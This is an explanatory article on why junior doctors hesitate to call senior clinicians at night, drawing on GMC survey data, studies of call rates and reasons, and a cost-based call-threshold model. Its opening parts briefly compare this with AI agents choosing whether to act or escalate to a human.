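# Why junior doctors hesitate to call senior clinicians, what it costs patients, and whether AI agents will under-escalate in the same way

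## Who decides whether to call a senior doctor at night?

In a hospital, escalation means passing a decision or a worry to someone with more authority or skill. At night, the person who decides whether to escalate is usually a junior doctor, a qualified doctor still in training. The senior clinician, who supervises the junior and has final responsibility for the patient, is usually at home and often asleep. Many junior doctors sometimes hesitate to call. Hesitating can be sensible, because specialists would soon be exhausted if they were woken for every question, but it can also leave a patient waiting until morning for help they could have had that night. Developers of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, and that can either act or ask their user) now face a similar decision, and some of the clearest descriptions of it come from their field.

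### Who is on the ward and who is at home

The problem extends to weekends and holidays, which doctors group with nights as "out of hours". In *A survey-based cross-sectional study of doctors’ expectations and experiences of non-technical skills*, Brown, Shaw and colleagues (2015) write that these hours make up 75% of the year, and that a skeleton staff of junior doctors, support workers and nurses then provides most of the care in UK hospitals. The same few people see both new emergency admissions and patients already on the wards who get worse. Juniors also cover specialties other than their own, so they may well have never met the patient whose blood pressure drops at 3 a.m.

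The term "junior doctor" spans a wide range of experience, and the names differ between countries.

| UK grade | Years of experience | Nearest US name |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (first foundation year) | under 1 | Intern |
| F2, then CT1 and CT2 (core trainee) | 1 to 3 | Resident |
| ST3 to ST9 (specialty trainee, often "registrar") | 4 or more | Senior resident or fellow |
| Consultant | training complete | Attending |

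The figures for the trainees come from Brown and colleagues. The US names are only rough equivalents, because the two countries divide training differently. Everyone in the first three rows is a junior doctor, including a registrar with eight years' experience.

Typically, a nurse notices that a patient looks worse and calls the F1 or F2. That doctor examines the patient, orders tests and starts the treatments that a new doctor can safely start, such as fluids, oxygen or a first dose of antibiotics. If these don't work, or the doctor can't explain what is wrong, the doctor usually calls a registrar, who decides whether to call the consultant. Several people therefore decide in turn whether to call the next person, and the process can fail before any doctor hears of the problem. Brown and colleagues cite a study in which nurses called doctors about half as often as local guidelines required.

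How much a junior doctor may decide alone depends on the doctor as well as the decision. *Promoting excellence*, the training standards of the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, requires supervisors to assess each trainee's competence, confidence and experience and set their level of supervision to match. Trainees may take a patient's consent only for procedures appropriate to their level. They must always have a supervisor who can "advise or attend as needed", and foundation doctors (F1 and F2) must also have a suitably qualified senior colleague on site. A foundation post therefore breaches the standards if the doctor's only source of help is a consultant at home. The GMC also requires hospitals to explain, at the start of each placement, how to get support from senior colleagues.

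The arrangement is looser for consultants. *Delegation and supervision of trainees* (2021), guidance from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, distinguishes four degrees of supervision. These range from a supervisor in the same room to "distant supervision", in which the supervisor is in another building, gives advice on call and can come to the hospital within an appropriate time. Much consultant cover at night is distant supervision. The rota determines which consultant a junior can expect to answer. Under NHS Employers' *Consultant Contract* (2023), a model contract for the UK health service, consultants may have to join an on-call rota for emergencies. The hospital may ask a consultant who is not on the rota to come back in exceptional circumstances, but that consultant has no duty to be reachable.

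A call can bring advice, which may take five minutes on the phone. It can bring permission for a step that the junior could carry out but should not decide on alone, such as moving a patient to intensive care. Or it can bring the consultant in person, because someone has to operate or because the description over the phone does not make sense. The junior often cannot tell beforehand which will be needed, and some disrupt the senior's sleep far more than others. ELFT's *Consultant On Calls* (2024), a paper on consultants' pay from East London NHS Foundation Trust, notes that the supplement for being on the rota does not cover the work a call creates, including telephone advice. The trust has repaid that work with time off, which consultants do not always find easy to take, so a call is a burden even to a consultant who answers it graciously.

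### The call threshold

Suppose that a junior doctor has a plan and thinks it has a probability *p* of being right. If the doctor acts alone, the expected cost is the chance of being wrong times the cost of an error: (1 − *p*) × error. If the doctor calls, the cost is that of the call, whatever the senior then says. Calling is the cheaper choice when call < (1 − *p*) × error, which rearranges to:

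*p* < 1 − (cost of a call ÷ cost of an error)

The right-hand side is the call threshold, the level of confidence below which the junior should call. A higher threshold means more calls. Because the units cancel, people using the rule only have to decide how many needless calls they would accept to prevent one error, without putting a monetary value on a human life.

That ratio varies between questions. If an error is twenty times as bad as a call, the threshold is 95%, and a doctor who is 90% sure should call. If an error is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and the same doctor should act without calling. A single standard such as "call if you are not sure" gets one of these cases wrong. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of AI agents' fixed confidence thresholds, which developers have to retune for each task.

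Junior doctors mostly do not have to work out exact probabilities at the bedside. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a machine-learning paper, points out that the exact probability is irrelevant once it is clear which side of the threshold it falls on. If the threshold is 80%, true probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A junior only needs to judge roughly whether they would be wrong more than about one time in twenty in a case like this.

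The rule came from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision, with separate weights for a wrong reading, a correct reading and a rejection, in which the machine declines to name the character. Engineers now call this the reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), traces the study of the option to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman, and uses the name "Chow's rule" for the rejection threshold that follows from such weights. According to the survey, the option makes sense only if a rejection is worse than a correct answer but better than a mistake, which is normally true of a call to a consultant.

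People who build AI agents use the same calculation. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the threshold formula above for a language model that can either carry out its own decision or hand it to a human, then measures the thresholds that models actually apply. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the formula to exam marking. A model gains 1 point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and it loses enough for a wrong answer that guessing improves its expected score only above a stated confidence. At 90% confidence, the penalty is 9 points. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats an agent's choice to ask as part of a wider theory, the value of information, which goes back to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. On that view, a question is worth asking only if the answer might change what happens next. This is a useful correction for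 junior doctors, because calling a consultant who would say "carry on" whatever they described would bring only reassurance and perhaps a share of the responsibility.

### What the rule takes for granted

The simple version assumes that the senior is always right, as do DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who treat the human's answer as the truth. But consultants make mistakes, and on the phone they depend on the junior's account of a patient they have not seen. If the senior is right with probability *s*, the same algebra gives a threshold of *s* minus the cost ratio. A consultant who is right 98% of the time would lower the threshold in the first example from 95% to 93%. The drop is larger if a poor phone call makes the consultant less likely to be right, which is one reason a visit can be worth more than advice by phone.

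It also assumes that a correct decision made alone carries no burden or benefit. The fuller version that Hendrickx and colleagues describe assigns a value to correct answers, usually zero. For a doctor in training, one could argue for a small benefit, since working a problem out alone teaches something and the training aims to build independence. If that benefit is as large as the burden of one call, the threshold in the example falls to about 90%. The argument is limited because a good conversation with a consultant also teaches something.

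The costs are guesses, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption that they are fixed and known as a limitation of their model. A real night also involves more than a single choice between acting and calling, because a junior can repeat a blood test, look again in half an hour, or ask the registrar first. Waiting is often reasonable, but it adds risk if the patient is getting worse, and the formula leaves that risk out unless someone adds it to the cost of an error.

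These refinements don't change the general picture much. The most important assumption is that *p* is accurate. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when a system has only estimated its confidence from data, and a junior doctor's confidence is always an estimate. They also distinguish two situations in which a machine should decline to answer, one where the case is ambiguous because two answers fit it about equally well, and another where the case is unlike anything in the system's training. Both happen on wards. The second is probably more dangerous, because a doctor who has never seen a condition may mistake it for a familiar one and not feel unsure at all.

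### Two juniors who do not call

The following numbers are invented. A call costs 1 and an error costs 20, so the threshold is 95%.

The first junior judges the case well, knowing that the plan has an 80% chance of being right. But ringing the consultant is embarrassing, which raises the burden of a call from 1 to 5 for the junior. An error would do the patient 20 units of harm, of which the junior feels only half, or 10. The junior therefore rings only when less than 1 − 5/10, or 50%, sure of the plan, and at 80% stays silent. When the patient's harm is counted in full, silence has an expected harm of 0.2 × 20 = 4, four times the burden of a call without the embarrassment. Embarrassment affects the decision more than the half-felt harm does. Without it, the threshold would be 90% and the junior would ring. If the junior felt the patient's harm in full but was still embarrassed, the threshold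 would be 75%, too low to prompt a call.

It seems better for the hospital to reduce embarrassment than to accept more errors because of it. If embarrassment is included in the sum, 75% is the correct threshold, and a junior at 80% confidence is right not to call. But the patient then bears the added risk of error, despite having no say in how the consultant answers the phone. The consultant could remove most of the embarrassment, which is the 4 in the sum, by answering differently.

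The second junior doesn't have these worries. This junior counts the call as 1 and the error as 20, and applies the correct threshold of 95%, calling whenever the plan seems less likely than that to be right. But the junior believes the plan is 97% likely to be right, when the real figure is 85%, and so doesn't call. The expected loss from staying silent is 3 (15% of 20), which is again more than the 1 for calling. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant error of this kind has the same effect as a lower threshold. Someone who overrates their own accuracy by 12 points and applies a threshold of 95% behaves like someone who judges their accuracy correctly and applies a threshold of 83%.

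This is why the two juniors are so hard to tell apart. A call record shows only that neither junior called, and both look like a doctor whose threshold is too low. But the first knew that help was worth having and did not ask for it, while the second did not know. The CMPA has supervisors consider separately whether a trainee knows when to ask for help and whether the trainee will ask in time. To distinguish the two after a night without calls, someone would have to know how sure the junior was at the time, before the outcome affected the junior's memory of it.

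A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. The first junior would call a kinder consultant, but the second still wouldn't, because they see no reason to call. Feedback on past mistakes might bring the second junior's 97% estimate closer to the truth, but the first already has an accurate estimate and disregards it for other reasons. Many real doctors presumably have both problems to some degree, and the effects add up. A junior with the first junior's reluctance to call and the second's overconfidence would have a working threshold of 38%.

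Juniors can also over-escalate, by calling when the expected harm from a mistake is smaller than the burden of asking. A consultant who takes ten such calls in a night has a fair grievance. But under-escalating can do more damage. In the invented example, a needless call wastes at most 1, the burden of the call itself, whereas staying silent with a plan that is certain to fail wastes 19. Over-escalation is also easier to notice, because the call wakes somebody up. Under-escalation is harder to notice because the first junior's plan will work four times in five and the second's more often than that, so on most mornings the consultant will find a patient who is doing well and a junior who seems to have coped.

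## How often do junior doctors hold back?

Under-escalation is hard to notice the next morning, so researchers have to look for it to find out how common it is. The GMC has asked juniors across the UK whether they feel hesitant about calling a senior clinician, and about one in five say they do, at least occasionally. A research team at four Harvard hospitals asked juniors about serious events on their wards and whether they had told the senior surgeon. In a third of cases they had not. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of doctors and the second a share of events, and neither is a rate of under-escalation.

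### The GMC's question

The GMC surveys all UK doctors in postgraduate training every year, and in 2025 it asked about hesitation for the first time. The *National training survey 2025* (2025) received replies from 50,637 juniors, a response rate of 70%, down six points from the year before. It asked how often, in their current post, they felt "apprehensive or hesitant about escalating a patient to the supervising clinician". That clinician could be their named supervisor or another doctor, so for a first-year doctor it might well be a registrar. A second question used the same wording for out-of-hours work.

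| | Daily or weekly | Monthly | Less than once a month | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the current post | 4% | 5% | 12% | 79% |
| Out of hours | 4% | 6% | 14% | 77% |

The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Overall, 21% felt some hesitation, though more than half of those felt it less than once a month. The 4% who felt it weekly or daily come to about 2,000 doctors.

The GMC puts the out-of-hours figure at 23%, only slightly higher. Any increase is odd, because the first question covers the whole post, including nights, so anyone who hesitates at night should also count in the first row. The two groups probably differ. The GMC describes the 23% as a share of those who work out of hours, and juniors who never do may lower the first figure. Some may also have thought the first question was about daytime work. Either way, the small gap is weak evidence that calling at night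 is only slightly harder. A junior who works a few weeks of nights a year and hesitates on many of them could still truthfully tick "less than once a month".

The 21% would include juniors who felt nervous but rang anyway and got good advice, as well as those who didn't call. On the other hand, some doctors may have been more inclined to answer "never" because their regulator was asking.

The GMC's (2025) press release was less precise than its report. It gave the share who hesitate as "nearly a third" in specialties such as surgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, medicine and emergency medicine. The report has 29% for surgery, 27% for obstetrics and gynaecology, and 26% for each of the other two, all closer to a quarter than to a third. The press release also said the 21% had hesitated in the last 12 months, although the question was about their current post. Many juniors change posts every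 four or six months, so the share who hesitate at some point in a full year may be higher.

The GMC notes that the same specialties report more workload stress, incivility and bullying, and that the most hesitant juniors were also more likely to experience burnout. A survey taken at one moment can't show which of these came first. Some juniors hesitate even though they think well of their supervision. Since 87% rated it good or very good and 21% hesitated to call, at least 8% or so must have done both.

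### No change in 2026, except perhaps in maternity care

The GMC ran the survey again between March and May 2026 and received 51,727 replies, a response rate of 68%. *The national training survey 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of juniors never feel hesitant, the same share as in the previous survey. The GMC lists this result under "Strengthened educational governance", although the figure did not change. The England edition of *The national training survey 2026* reports a one-point fall to 78% in England, where more than four-fifths of the respondents work. Because the figures are rounded, the actual fall could be close to zero, and two years are too few to show a trend.

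Hesitation about escalating may really have risen in one specialty, obstetrics and gynaecology. Fitness to Practise News' *GMC analysis highlights burnout, workload pressures and speaking-up concerns among maternity doctors* (2026) describes a later GMC report on the specialty, in which 31% of juniors had felt hesitant about escalating, against 21% across all specialties. Healthcare Today's *Trainee burnout threatens safe maternity care* (2026) gives the same two figures and attributes them to a survey covering the last four years, but that period can't apply to this question, which the GMC only introduced in 2025. If the 31% comes from 2026 alone, it is four points up on the year before. If the GMC averaged the two years, the 2026 figure would have to be around 35%. The GMC may instead have calculated the percentage differently in the later report, for example by leaving out juniors who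 answered "not applicable", in which case the change in method could explain part of the rise.

### First-year doctors hesitate most

The 21% is an average, and the share falls steeply with experience. *The future of education in an evolving landscape*, a poster by Gogo, Jenkins and Sleet of the GMC comparing Scotland with the whole UK, splits the 2025 answers by grade. It excludes anyone who answered "not applicable", leaving 4,315 juniors in Scotland and 48,898 in the UK as a whole. ST1 and ST2, the first two years of specialty training, are at about the same level as the core trainee grades CT1 and CT2.

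| Grade | Scotland | UK |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 46.1% | 38.6% |
| F2 | 26.7% | 28.0% |
| ST1 | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| ST2 | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| ST3 | 14.8% | 15.9% |
| ST4 | 13.5% | 16.9% |
| ST5 | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| ST6 | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| ST7 | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| ST8 | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Much of the fall in hesitation comes after the first year, so the doctors who make the first call are the most likely to hesitate. This matters for patients because a registrar's willingness to ring the consultant doesn't help if the F1 doesn't ring the registrar.

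The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Among F1 doctors, 48.9% hesitated in Northern Ireland, 37.8% in England and 35.2% in Wales. Scottish juniors were slightly more positive than the UK average about every aspect of training compared in the poster, including the quality of supervision, but their F1s were more hesitant. The most senior groups are probably small. No ST8s in Wales or Northern Ireland reported hesitating, and Scotland's 10.5% may represent only a few people. Gogo and colleagues describe the results as a trend rather than a definitive conclusion.

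Each row of the table contains different people, so differences between rows don't show how one doctor's confidence changes over time. Some of the most uncomfortable juniors may have left before reaching ST8. Those who stay also have fewer occasions to hesitate, because they can handle more problems themselves.

### Who answers "never"

Of the two invented juniors in the previous section, only the embarrassed one would be counted in the GMC's 21%. The overconfident one feels no hesitation and truthfully answers "never". The 79% therefore includes both juniors who call whenever they should and juniors who don't realise that they should. More training in recognising serious illness could even raise the 21%, if some overconfident juniors learned to see when they needed help but were embarrassed to ask.

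The GMC also asked UK juniors how often they felt forced to cope beyond their clinical competence. In the data behind the poster by Gogo and colleagues, 77.5% said less than once a month or never. The other 22.5% felt this at least monthly, but only 9% hesitated to escalate that often. Even if all of the 9% were also among the 22.5%, roughly 13% of juniors regularly felt out of their depth without regularly hesitating to call. They may have called and received too little help, or been too busy to call.

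### Silence about a colleague's unsafe practice

A separate finding, also about one in five, is easy to confuse with the GMC's. It comes from a study led by Wen Wang of the University of Leicester, which the British Sociological Association publicised in September 2026. The study surveyed 1,151 early-career doctors in 25 English hospital trusts between May and July 2023. About 20% said that fear of conflict had stopped them from speaking up about unsafe practice during the previous year. About 22% agreed that they had kept silent because raising concerns would be futile, and 26% that they had kept silent about unprofessional behaviour because they feared for their careers.

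These doctors were describing a failure to report what they had seen, which is different from failing to ask for help with a patient. A junior who rings a consultant about a falling blood pressure is asking for help the consultant is paid to give, whereas one who reports that the consultant operates carelessly is accusing someone who may later write their reference. Reporting is much riskier for the junior, and that risk would change little if consultants were friendlier on the phone.

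The percentages are also built differently, because each statement combines silence with a reason for it. A doctor who kept silent for some other reason would disagree, and a doctor with several reasons could agree with all three, so the figures can't be added together. They are also shares of all the doctors surveyed, some of whom presumably saw nothing unsafe, so the share of witnesses who kept quiet is probably higher. Wang's study is good evidence that many juniors are afraid to speak up, but it can't be used to estimate how many patients waited until morning before a senior was called.

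### Counting calls at four Harvard hospitals

To measure how often juniors hold back, researchers need to know when there was something to call about. In *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services*, ElBardissi, Regenbogen and colleagues (2009) decided in advance which events counted as critical. They then picked surgical services at random and asked the juniors there whether any such event had happened and what they had told the attending surgeon. A later list by the same group gives an idea of the events they meant, including cardiac arrest, an unplanned blood transfusion and a transfer into intensive care.

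The juniors described 80 critical events and had not told the attending about 26 of them (33%). With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 23% to 43%. When juniors did call, they found every attending receptive, including those covering for a colleague. The attending changed the patient's management in 18 of the 54 conversations (33%).

A call with a one in three chance of changing the plan is worth making if the average change is worth more than three times the burden of the call. That condition is easy to meet when a patient has just gone into intensive care. If attendings would have changed the plan just as often in the 26 missed events, about nine more patients would have had different treatment. The real number is probably lower, because juniors presumably rang about the cases that worried them most.

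The weekend results are useful because an attending's visit doesn't depend on the junior deciding to call. ElBardissi and colleagues interviewed randomly chosen patients on weekends and read their charts. Attendings had visited 42% of the patients that day, while 21% had gone two days or more without a visit. When attendings visited, they changed the junior's plan 46% of the time. They may have seen the sickest patients first, so this may not be the rate for an average patient. Still, it doesn't support the idea that attendings change plans only when a junior is already worried. In a separate weekend count, senior residents had not discussed their patients with an attending 16% of the time, and this rate varied widely between surgical services.

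### Were the juniors wrong about which calls mattered?

The most striking number in the Harvard study is that the juniors thought a call unnecessary for safe care in 61 of the 80 events. Next to the 18 changed plans, this looks like proof that they misjudged when they needed help. It may be true, but the published totals don't establish it, because the abstract doesn't report how the two groups overlap. The totals only limit what the overlap can be:

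| | Junior thought a call necessary | Junior thought a call unnecessary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the attending | 0 to 19 | 35 to 54 | 54 |
| Did not tell the attending | 0 to 19 | 7 to 26 | 26 |
| Total | 19 | 61 | 80 |

The juniors thought at most 19 of the 54 conversations were necessary. All 18 changes could have come from those 19, in which case the juniors' judgement was excellent and they were right that the other calls were pointless. All 18 could also have come from the other calls. If the changes were spread evenly across the conversations, at least 12 came from calls the juniors thought unnecessary. An even spread seems a more natural guess than either extreme, but it is only a guess.

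A changed plan doesn't prove that the original was unsafe. The juniors were judging whether the patient would be safe without a call, and an attending might change an antibiotic or bring a scan forward even though the original plan would also have worked. Some changes may have reflected the attending's preference, and a few may have been mistakes.

The totals show that juniors made at least 35 calls that they thought safe care didn't require. They must have had other reasons for calling, such as custom or knowing that the attending would want to hear. This suggests that juniors will call even when they aren't convinced they need help. The hospitals later relied on a similar willingness when they made such calls compulsory, after which juniors failed to report only 1 event in 47.

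The reasons for the 26 missed calls are less certain. ElBardissi and colleagues attribute them more to juniors thinking a call was unnecessary than to attendings being unwilling to take one. MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication* reports that Caprice Greenberg, a co-author, was more even-handed at a surgical conference, saying that juniors "either felt unempowered to call" or thought it wasn't necessary. The researchers could only ask afterwards, when a junior who had been too embarrassed to call might find it easier to say there had been no need. If the juniors answered frankly, though, many of the missed calls at Harvard came from doctors who felt no hesitation, and the GMC's question would not have picked them up.

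## Why do they not call?

Researchers have mostly studied why juniors don't call by interviewing them. This works well for juniors who knew that help was worth having but kept quiet, since they usually remember why, but badly for those who never noticed the danger and so have no decision to describe. Interview studies will therefore report more embarrassment and pride than overconfidence, whatever the real proportions are. They are still the best evidence of what juniors consider when they know they are unsure, and doctors in several countries give similar accounts.

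### Protecting a reputation

For *Preserving professional credibility* (2009), Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues spent 216 hours observing teams on medical wards and in emergency departments at three Canadian teaching hospitals, and held brief interviews afterwards. They then showed videotaped scenes in 36 longer interviews, to bring out influences that doctors don't normally put into words. Most of the 124 participants were residents or medical students, but 31 were attendings and eight were nurses.

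Whether juniors asked for help depended partly on how important the clinical question was and whether someone at their level was expected to handle it. It also depended on how easy the supervisor was to reach and to approach, and on the junior's skill, wish for independence and concern about being evaluated. Some of these are good reasons to call or not to call. An error on an important question can do more harm, and a skilled junior is less likely to make one. But a supervisor's bad temper or an upcoming evaluation mainly changes what the junior risks by calling, as embarrassment did in the invented example.

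The juniors believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. *Preserving Professional Credibility* lists four tactics they used to limit the damage: working out a plan before asking, building a case for why the question mattered, saving questions for a good moment, and choosing carefully whom to ask. Making a plan first is probably good for everyone, since a consultant can judge a proposal faster than an open question. Saving questions up is dangerous when a patient is getting worse, though it does no harm with routine matters such as discharge letters. If juniors call only when they can build a case that a problem is serious, consultants will hear few of the vague worries that they might have recognised as early signs of one.

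Dutch residents gave a similar account ten years later. Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2021), in *An act of performance*, interviewed 18 residents in Amsterdam, half in their first two years of training and half in their fifth or sixth. Some said they never asked for help, or avoided the phrase, so the interviewer began by asking about "checking" and "consulting". Surveys with direct questions about needing help may well miss doctors like these.

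The residents described asking for help as something their supervisor would grade. One said her assessment would suffer if a supervisor took her question as a sign that she didn't know something. Asking about minor problems, such as a slightly abnormal blood result, was especially awkward. The residents thought a supervisor's opinion would generally be better for the patient, but also that a competent doctor would manage without it. They insisted that holding back had never interfered with safe care. Jansen and colleagues were not sure that patients always got the best care, and noted that the residents may have been giving the answer expected of them.

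It is less clear how supervisors react. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* (Wiese, Kilty and Bennett, 2018) reviewed 90 papers on how hospital juniors learn from their seniors, 17 of which contributed to its findings on asking for support. It concludes that juniors who actively request help may be given fewer opportunities and closer supervision, but also that supervisors trust juniors who know their limits and distrust those who seem overconfident. It cites seven studies for the value of knowing one's limits and only two for the penalty on asking. A junior who asks well may therefore gain more trust than most juniors expect. Closer supervision is also not clearly a penalty, because it is the right response to someone who needs more help, even if that person experiences it as a loss of standing.

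### Independence as part of being a doctor

*'It's a Cultural Expectation...'* (2009), a companion paper by Kennedy's team, examines where the pressure to work alone comes from. It reports the same 216 hours of observation and the same number of long interviews as the credibility paper, and its 88 observed team members and 36 interviewees add up to that paper's 124 participants. The two papers almost certainly use the same data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

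The pressure not to call came partly from the hospitals, through heavy workloads and constant evaluation, and partly from the juniors themselves. They saw doctors as high achievers who work autonomously, and they wanted to be recognised as doctors. Kennedy and colleagues describe juniors as reluctant to ask for help unless they think it is "absolutely necessary".

This is a much stricter test than the call threshold, because a junior whose plan will probably work does not strictly need to call. A junior who calls only when stuck might have a working threshold of 50% or lower, even if they are not embarrassed to call and have judged the patient correctly. They would answer "never" to the GMC's question, as the overconfident junior would.

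The same standard may explain part of the Harvard result, in which juniors thought a call unnecessary in most of the critical events. Some may have known that the attending might improve the plan, but didn't think this made a call necessary. Feedback on their diagnostic accuracy would not change what these juniors do, because their estimates are already accurate. They would need to hear from the attending which problems are worth a call.

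Juniors seem to have few such conversations. The Amsterdam residents said supervisors very rarely explained when they wanted to be asked, so residents worked out each supervisor's preferences from nurses and one another. The more senior residents felt that working alone became more important as they advanced, and feared a lasting reputation for indecision. This is a little surprising, because the GMC's figures show hesitation falling steeply with experience. Part of the fall may be because more experienced juniors see managing alone as their job, and so no longer think of not calling as hesitation.

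Kennedy and colleagues suggest involving juniors when supervisors seek help, so that juniors see that established doctors ask for help too. They based this suggestion on the theory that newcomers learn a trade by joining in its work, but did not test the suggestion.

### Costs to the patient, the junior and the team

Juniors weigh other things besides the fear of looking incompetent. In *To call or not to call* (2008), first-year doctors from a range of hospitals in the north of England described how they decided whether to contact a senior. They estimated the likelihood and severity of a bad outcome, much as in the threshold formula, but considered outcomes for themselves and their teams as well as for their patients. They relied especially on what had happened in earlier cases. This method is reasonable but has a serious weakness for first-year doctors, who have few earlier cases to draw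 on and may have seen none like the current patient.

The paper concludes that no fixed instruction could have covered every combination of circumstances these doctors faced. This is probably true of the full range of night-time decisions, but an instruction might still cover a few severe events, such as a cardiac arrest, that would justify a call in almost any circumstances.

Wiese and colleagues found that juniors were reluctant to ring at night partly because they might annoy the senior, and partly because a tired senior might be less effective the next day. Annoyance is a burden on the junior that the hospital should try to remove. Tiredness is a real drawback for the team, and the hospital should take it into account, because a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. may have patients to operate on at 9. But the junior has to guess how much a call will affect the senior's work, and someone who dislikes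 ringing anyway has a motive to overestimate it.

A recent Japanese study shows several of these motives in one procedure, the insertion of a chest drain, which is a tube passed through the chest wall to let out air or fluid from around the lung. Takeda, Kasai and colleagues (2024), in *Complications Rate and a Multidimensional Analysis of Their Causes of Tube Thoracostomy*, reviewed 169 insertions at Chiba University Hospital between 2019 and 2022. Doctors with up to six years' experience carried out 156 of them. Of these, 6 of the 22 done without a senior present led to a complication (27%), compared with 13 of the 134 done with a senior present (10%). The most common complication across all 169 was a kinked or blocked tube, and no patient died of a complication.

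The comparison is suggestive but rests on only 19 complications. Doctors working without a senior may also have been treating more urgent cases, often at night and without an assistant, and the analysis can't separate the effects of these factors. Complications were also more common out of hours (6 of 26 procedures, compared with 13 of 130 during normal hours), although that difference could more easily have arisen by chance.

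Takeda and colleagues then interviewed six respiratory doctors in their eighth year after graduation, and asked why they had not called their supervisors outside working hours. One typical answer was "My supervisor might get angry if I call him." Other answers were that the supervisor should be able to rest when off duty, and that the doctor had developed too much professional pride to call for help. Six doctors are too few to show how common each motive is, and the interviewers took it as given that the doctors had not called. But the researchers told the doctors that the interview was not about blame, and the answers are unusually frank.

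These reasons also need different responses. A supervisor can deal with the fear of anger by not getting angry. Juniors who want to let the supervisor rest are being considerate, but the supervisor might well prefer to be woken, and only the supervisor can tell them that. Pride is harder for a supervisor to change, because a pleasant answer on the phone doesn't make the caller feel less in need of help.

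The Chiba doctors could also wait. Many said they would insert a drain at night even if the patient was stable and could wait until morning, when more help would be available. Waiting carried some risk, because a collapsed lung can suddenly become an emergency. But one typical answer was that the doctor would rather face complications from acting than trouble from failing to act. Fear of blame is usually a reason to ask for help, but here it led doctors to perform a possibly non-urgent procedure alone.

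### Whom they ask first

Junior doctors who don't call the consultant have often asked someone else. At the University of Chicago in 2006, 42 second- and third-year residents described decisions from a recent night on call, including 18 incidents in which they had been uncertain. They usually turned first to other residents and the medical literature, then to senior residents, then to fellows in the relevant specialty, and asked the attending only if the question was still unresolved.

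The attendings often gave residents their home and mobile numbers, and the programme's director had told residents to call at least once a night about new admissions. Residents still held back because the custom was to work up the hierarchy, and because they feared losing autonomy, exposing gaps in their knowledge, facing repercussions and being a bother. They went to the attending sooner when a patient clearly needed more intensive care, or when they had to choose between several treatments and thought the attending's experience would settle the choice.

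Asking a colleague first is often sensible. The Amsterdam residents said that a fellow resident was sometimes better than the supervisor at a particular skill, such as ultrasound. But they also tried out questions on nurses and other residents first, for instance by asking whether an ECG looked abnormal enough to mention. Jansen and colleagues point out that this let residents appear competent when they did ask a supervisor. It also means that the supervisor never hears the questions that residents drop after talking to a colleague.

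Some more invented numbers show what is lost if the search stops too early. Suppose again that a junior is 80% sure of a plan, that an error costs 20 and that a call to the consultant costs 1. Asking another junior costs only 0.2, but that colleague is right 85% of the time and the consultant 98%. If the junior follows whatever advice is given, the expected losses are:

| Choice | Burden of asking | Expected harm from error | Total |
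|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask another junior | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Ring the consultant | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Asking the colleague is better than asking nobody, but most of the avoidable loss remains. It also feels like having asked for help, so a confident answer may remove the junior's doubts even though the chance of error has hardly changed. The colleague is more useful for saying "ring the consultant", particularly to a junior who would otherwise have been too embarrassed to call.

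Each step also takes time. The delay may not matter if the question is which antibiotic to use, but when a patient's blood pressure is falling, three conversations before the consultant hears anything could take up the time when the consultant would have been most useful.

### Seniors who are hard to reach

Some juniors know they need help and would ask for it, but can't easily get it. One answer in Chiba described a rule that the doctor on call should not ring another respiratory doctor for support. A junior who obeys that rule isn't held back by overconfidence or embarrassment, and friendlier supervisors wouldn't help while the rule stood.

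Urgency can have the same effect. *Asking for help* (2009) studied a Boston teaching hospital that offered residents expert supervision, day and night, for two bedside procedures: placing a catheter in a large vein and draining fluid from around the lung with a needle. The hospital recommended the service but did not require it. Over nine months, 69 residents recorded 191 procedures and used the service for 79 of them (41%).

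| Urgency, as the resident judged it | Procedures | Used the service |
|---|---|---|
| Elective | 54 | 32 (59%) |
| Urgent | 120 | 42 (35%) |
| Emergency | 17 | 5 (29%) |

Residents used the service more for patients with three or more other illnesses, which suggests that they recognised some of the risk and acted on it. Yet they used it less when the procedure was urgent. The delay is part of the burden of calling, so if the supervisor would take half an hour to arrive and the patient couldn't wait, going ahead was correct. If there was time to wait, some residents were probably overconfident. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was overconfidence or poor access, and called for further work to find out.

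The lack of supervision is harder to excuse when the resident is a beginner. In 27 of the procedures, the resident reported never having done one before. In 11 of those, no attending or fellow from inside or outside the service supervised. A more experienced resident may have been in the room, and some of these cases may have been emergencies. But someone putting a catheter into a large vein for the first time almost certainly knows that expert help would be useful.

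In general practice (family medicine outside hospital), the supervisor is usually in the next room but is seeing patients too. Esack (2025), a trainee in Worcestershire, writes in *Knocking for help* that a junior has to leave a patient mid-consultation and interrupt a colleague's consultation. *With a grain of salt?* (Sturman, Jorm and Parker, 2020) reports similar complaints from five focus groups with 16 trainees in Brisbane. Trainees described waiting up to 20 minutes for a supervisor to finish with a patient. Some went ahead with a plan in the meantime and risked having to reverse it in front of their own patient.

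Some of the Brisbane trainees also doubted their supervisors' advice, a reason that hospital studies mention less often. They thought older doctors prescribed antibiotics too readily, so they discounted those doctors' advice about antibiotics. If they were right, it was reasonable to call less, because a call is less useful when the senior is less reliable. But an overconfident junior would also doubt good advice, so the doubt alone doesn't show who is mistaken.

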